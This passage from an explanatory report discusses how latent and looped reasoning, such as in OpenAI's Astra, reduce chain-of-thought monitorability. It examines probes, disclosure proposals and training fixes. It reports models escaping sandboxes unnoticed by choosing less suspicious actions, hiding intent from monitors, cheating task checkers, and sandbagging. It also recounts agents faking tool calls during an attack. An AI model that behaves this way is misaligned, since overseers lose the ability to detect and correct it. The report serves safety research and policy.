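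AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to omit the content, these results don't show how often they do so unprompted.

A third experiment had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and an unidentified newer model, code-named Derwent, did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most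 complicated actions.

The sandbox results are relevant to the argument about architecture because they come from more than one model and involve no chain of thought. More capable models can apparently get past a monitor by choosing less suspicious actions, so a developer who avoids loops could still face this problem. The results don't show whether loops caused Astra's jump on mathematics. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

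### Why Astra became harder to monitor

An OpenAI researcher attributed the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater capability rather than its architecture. In the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in chain-of-thought control. It found that this control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, and that the increase correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. It was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the content of Astra's chains of thought to any significant degree.

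That denial covers control over written reasoning, but not the ability to solve problems without writing the reasoning out. This ability probably did more to lower Astra's scores in ordinary use, since most of the drop came from short or empty chains of thought.

OpenAI drew the same distinction two months later. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the two abilities separately and found different causes. Reasoning without text improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity before later training. Control over the written chain of thought could increase through reinforcement learning and through training on text generated by other models. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning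 as developers scale them up.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without written reasoning. This supports the view that capability is responsible for Astra's long horizon. Pachocki's reply also supports it, because if Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone can hardly explain a horizon several times longer than that of any model AISI had tested before.

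But the capability and architecture explanations are compatible. Developers add loops because they hope the model will predict text better for its size. Astra's loops could have lowered its perplexity, and the lower perplexity could have let it do more without writing. draganover also argues that an architectural change can increase this ability beyond what perplexity predicts. To measure that extra effect, a developer could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity and compare their time horizons.

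The role of reinforcement learning is no clearer. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models in 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI found that a model's control over its written chain of thought fell quickly with more reinforcement learning, but Astra's control rose. Something about the training must have changed, and in September OpenAI was still investigating what.

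Astra therefore provides very little evidence about rewarding internal states. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI rewarded Astra's latent states directly. If Astra is a looped model, an ordinary reward for correct answers would have trained its loops indirectly, as GRPO does with Ouro. OpenAI could also have rewarded each loop's prediction, as RLTT does, or done neither. Any of these could produce a model that writes less and solves more, so the card can't be used to determine which one happened. No one has published a controlled comparison that trains two copies of one model on the same problems and directly rewards the latent states of only one. Astra does show that overseers can lose much of their view of a model's reasoning while it still reasons in ordinary words.

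### Activation probes in deployment

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the results underline the need for ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Probes on hidden states, also called activation probes, are an obvious candidate, but OpenAI made limited use of them at Astra's release. The production monitor read the inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and outputs, and the card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation. In the biology tests, OpenAI used probes to identify refusals, which it counted as successes to avoid underestimating what Astra knew.

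Refusals are easy to detect because they are common, people can label them reliably, and the visible text usually confirms them. OpenAI most needs help detecting sandbagging, because the answers contain so little evidence of it, but genuine examples for training a probe are much harder to find. The obvious source would be runs in which researchers instructed Astra to underperform. A probe trained on these might learn to recognise the instruction, which would be absent if a model deliberately underperformed without being told to. Ramjee's experiment with planted triggers had the same weakness.

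If Astra does loop, its developers would also have to choose which loop to read, because answers can change between loops, as they did in Ouro. Reading every loop would avoid that choice but take more compute.

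## Arguments about the risks and about what developers should do

Nobody has published a measurement of how rewarding a leading model's latent states affects its monitorability, so the debate relies heavily on expert argument. Experts can connect findings from separate experiments, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because they draw on the same few papers and on whatever companies disclose. The case for concern also has several steps, some better supported than others.

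### The case for concern

Korbak and colleagues argue that in an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. The model therefore has to use text as working memory when a task needs a long enough chain of dependent steps. They say people can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this a less reliable basis for monitoring, since a model could stop doing it.

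The claim that latent reasoning removes the need to write is hard to dispute for Coconut, which feeds last-layer states straight back into the first layer. It is less certain that models would write less. In a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), the forum user nostalgebraist asks whether latent and written reasoning are substitutes or complements. Yang and colleagues' experiments give some support to both answers. Their 8-billion-parameter model did far better when it could both write and use continuous thoughts, but its text shrank by a third when they rewarded brevity.

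An outcome reward reinforces whatever leads to the right answer, whether or not it is readable. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has an advantage for written reasoning. If nobody scores the text, a model gains nothing by hiding its intentions there, which helps explain why chains of thought sometimes contain phrases like "Let's hack". The same applies to continuous thoughts, although nothing in the reward keeps them readable.

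Scoring the latent states themselves, as Özeren and Assenmacher did with their value head, is riskier because the model can learn to produce whatever states score well. OpenAI researchers saw the same problem with written reasoning in *CoT Monitoring*. Light training against a monitor improved behaviour, but with too much, the models kept cheating and hid their intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even when the reward ignores the reasoning, a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training on checkable answers can make written reasoning easier to monitor, although the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard.

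The last step in the argument is that overseers lose early warning of misconduct. Critics often cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 blog post that collects reactions to OpenAI's model, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack. He says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had faked some of their tool calls, and Greenblatt argues that latent reasoning would have let them invent a much more elaborate false story without writing down the plan.

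Correcting a model would be harder too. A developer who reads "Let's hack" in a model's written reasoning can look for the flaw in the training task that the model is exploiting. If the decision to cheat is in a vector that nobody can decode, the developer sees only the result. Penalising that result might stop the cheating, or it might teach the model to cheat less visibly.

All this assumes that serious misconduct takes a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for actions that require planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, but they call it an open question. Reading a model's text was never a dependable safeguard against misconduct that the model can carry out in a single pass.

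### How much written reasoning is worth

One reply to the critics is that written reasoning is already an incomplete and sometimes unfaithful record, so losing it would matter less. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeing a model's reasoning does not guarantee that a judge can assess it correctly. Three language models rated 59 analyses of possible security flaws as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet matched the human label only 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

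A second study tested whether a monitor could tell when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor succeeded, but so did a simple rule based only on the answer, so reading the model's reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

However, judging a technical analysis is harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat, and monitors are mainly useful for noticing such plans. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. So an imperfect record of the reasoning can still be worth keeping. This reply would be much stronger if reading the chain of thought stopped improving detection.

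A second reply is that written reasoning is useful now but unlikely to last. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI calls it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and opposes coordinating the industry around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answers that expecting something to break eventually is a poor reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes both.

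*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives reasons for the decline in monitorability that don't depend on loops. Pachocki notes that models are getting better at controlling their written reasoning or doing without it, and that they now mix it with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. If Pachocki is right, banning latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it. There is still reason to avoid speeding up the loss, because a year or two of useful monitoring would help while developers try to build replacements.

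### Better tools and small increases in depth

The most hopeful reply is that tools for reading hidden states will improve. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September 2026 that, within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its written reasoning. Greenblatt doubts this and adds that internals-based tools could become the better monitors simply because written reasoning becomes less useful, which would offer little reassurance. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that his field makes readable reasoning unnecessary and calls the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability".

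The experiments so far favour Greenblatt and Nanda. Probes worked poorly on some unfamiliar questions, and natural language autoencoders often produce false claims. A better test of roon's prediction would compare both kinds of monitor on the same capable model while its written reasoning was still informative.

Few people argue that latent reasoning would be good in itself. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* makes a case for it, but its author thinks the main point is about 80% likely to be false.

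There is more agreement about small increases in depth. The researcher xuan, also quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, compares looping to adding more layers and says that something like 100 passes before each token would be a reason to worry more. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the news about Astra "very bad if true". Pachocki then stated that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Larsen called this "great news", although outsiders had no way to check the company's figure.

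Nanda isn't too worried about twice as many layers either. He and Greenblatt fear that developers will keep adding loops until the written reasoning no longer matters. That is a prediction about what companies will do, so a technical finding about Astra can't settle it.

### Whether competition makes adoption likely

Hao, who led the work on Coconut, thought leading companies were unlikely to adopt latent reasoning soon because it would require heavy re-engineering (Quanta Magazine, 2025, quoted in a DeepLearning.AI forum post). Looping takes less redesign, and by September 2026 news outlets were reporting that OpenAI had used it.

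Looped models appeal to companies mainly because they could cost less. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about safety experts' concerns over Astra, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That range probably overstates what a company would save. Running a layer twice takes about as much computation as running two separate layers, so the direct saving is in memory. Computing costs fall only if the looped model can be smaller or generate less text for the same performance.

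Kahn also mentions that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's outputs. This adds little incentive for OpenAI because, as Pachocki notes, it has hidden its models' chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model.

The published experiments give companies a weaker reason to go further. At equal reward, latent and written reasoning were about equally accurate in most comparisons, and the biggest savings came with small models on mathematics. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists a reason to expect a change, which is that a model loses information when it converts its state to words. As a reason to doubt it, the post suggests that reasoning in language may be a local optimum, a good solution that takes a lot of training to improve on. On this evidence, a modest number of loops looks much more likely than a complete move to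 continuous thoughts. But company research is mostly secret, and a large provider would find it hard to ignore a method that cut costs by even a fifth.

Companies may also act on what they think their rivals are doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) argues that each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for readable reasoning without assurance that the others will too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

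### Avoiding latent reasoning or limiting it

The simplest proposal is for developers to agree not to build such models. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, wants leading companies to commit never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model. He doesn't think Astra is one.

A ban would need a careful definition. A ban on every reward applied to internal states would rule out steering vectors, which leave the model's reasoning in text. It would also rule out Butt and colleagues' soft-token training, after which a model can reason in ordinary words. A ban on deploying models that reason in continuous thoughts would allow both and still exclude Coconut. Neither ban would stop ordinary training from making written reasoning less informative. In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning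 in its current form could block training methods that make models safer.

Another option is to allow latent computation up to a limit. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit there. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, thinks companies should agree on shared bounds.

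A limit on opaque serial depth would rule out long chains of continuous thoughts. But adding rewards doesn't change the depth, so measuring it can't show what a method such as RLTT teaches a looped model to do in its loops. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring performance could reveal some of the change, if the tests include the kind of misconduct that has become harder to see.

Korbak and colleagues suggest a less rigid approach, in which developers weigh monitorability scores together with other evidence. If the scores fall during training, a developer could go back to an earlier copy of the model. This would work well for rewards on latent states, because the earlier copy has the same architecture and any difference between the two comes from the training.

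### Checked information about architecture and monitoring

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to disclose information rather than commit to avoiding particular designs. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements.

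The proposal also suggests comparing a new method's gains when the model answers without written reasoning to its overall gains. This could reveal an effect of rewards that can't be seen by measuring depth, such as LoopRPT's much larger gains when Ouro had to answer without written reasoning. Such a gap would be a warning sign for evaluators, though it wouldn't show what the model was doing in place of written reasoning.

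For direct evidence, Redwood Research recommends stress tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Evaluators would start with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade detection, in case it was deliberately doing badly on the test. Companies would give outside experts the full results and publish their policy on trading monitorability for performance. The proposal acknowledges that the depth measure could miss agents that communicate unreadably by sharing parts of their stored internal states, since this adds little depth.

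Davies and Bearman chose five indicators from 21 candidates, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. The last column of the table lists what each indicator would probably show for a model rewarded for answers it reaches through continuous thoughts.

| Condition | What developers would disclose | Likely result for rewarded continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning exists and is necessary | Raw reasoning and architecture details, to qualified outsiders | Reveals the missing text and the latent steps |
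| People can read it | Legibility score from 0 to 4 | Could be perfect for the little text that remains |
| It reflects the computation | Several tests of faithfulness | Could show that changing the text has no effect on the answer |
| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Rises if the actions look innocent |
| Reading it adds to watching actions | Difference in detection with and without the reasoning | Falls towards zero |

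None of these indicators would reveal what the continuous thoughts contain. Disclosing the architecture matters most in this case, because without it a high legibility score could be misleading. The other indicators would matter more for a looped model that still writes at length.

Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each of the five indicators, but none had reported all five. The companies' tests differ too much for close comparison, and most of the results come from private evaluations. OpenAI has promised to include monitorability results in future system cards as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has also released datasets and code that other developers can use.

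Disclosure works only if someone acts on it. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted criticism and released the model anyway, so damage to a company's reputation may not be enough. Pachocki wants continued development to be subject to mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice already has developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office.

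### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, try to improve the text itself. They add a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's own answer. For each attempt, they calculate

log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log of the average p(answer | reasoning) over all attempts at the problem

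This score estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one gives the answer 70. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.3 and the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model would answer −50 with the same probability whatever reasoning it had written, the score is zero. The method then divides the score by the answer's length, scales it and caps it.

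Anwar and colleagues tested this on three tasks that a model could cheat at. In a programming task, the model could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one, earned the reward. A second model read the first model's reasoning and judged whether it was cheating.

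With only the task reward, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and Lean, although nothing rewarded the model for fooling it. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor as well made the deception worse on all three tasks. In one example with both rewards, the model worked through a problem about melting snowballs, reached 1/2 and then answered −50. When the researchers kept both rewards and added the new one, the model stopped cheating in programming, never started in mathematics and cheated much less in Lean. On the snowball problem, it now honestly reported the 1/2 it had reached, although the correct answer was 1/5.

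Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, or how completely it accounts for the answer.

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and passing the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, passing the monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were close to 4 in every case, including those where the model was deceiving its monitor. In mathematics, the deceptive model also scored nearly as high on coverage as the one trained to be informative. Developers who disclosed only these two scores could therefore miss the deception.

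The new reward also has loopholes. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with prompts that described the reward. The share of chains that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26% with a detailed description and to 55% with a brief one. Another model classified only about 1% of attempts as deliberate gaming.

A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. One of the five runs with the new reward produced reasoning the monitor couldn't follow. That run had the highest information score of all, although it did badly on the equations. The score depends on whether the model itself can use the reasoning, so reasoning that only the model understands can still score highly. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with a different model,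 which couldn't decode such reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

For the same reason, the reward wouldn't make continuous thoughts readable. A vector that determines the answer would score well even if nobody could decode it. In a looped model, or one that mixes text with latent steps, the reward could still discourage text unconnected to the answer. But the model could settle on an answer in its hidden states and then write a plausible explanation that leads to it. If different attempts reached different answers this way, each explanation would predict its own answer and earn the reward.

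*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes limiting hidden computation directly, by training models to stop early on easy-to-predict tokens instead of using all their layers. With less computation available inside each pass, the model should have to write down more of its reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of looping, and it would make a model's answers depend more on its text. Its proposers expect it to improve monitorability but were still looking for collaborators when they described it. A company would also have to accept longer outputs, which latent reasoning is meant to shorten.
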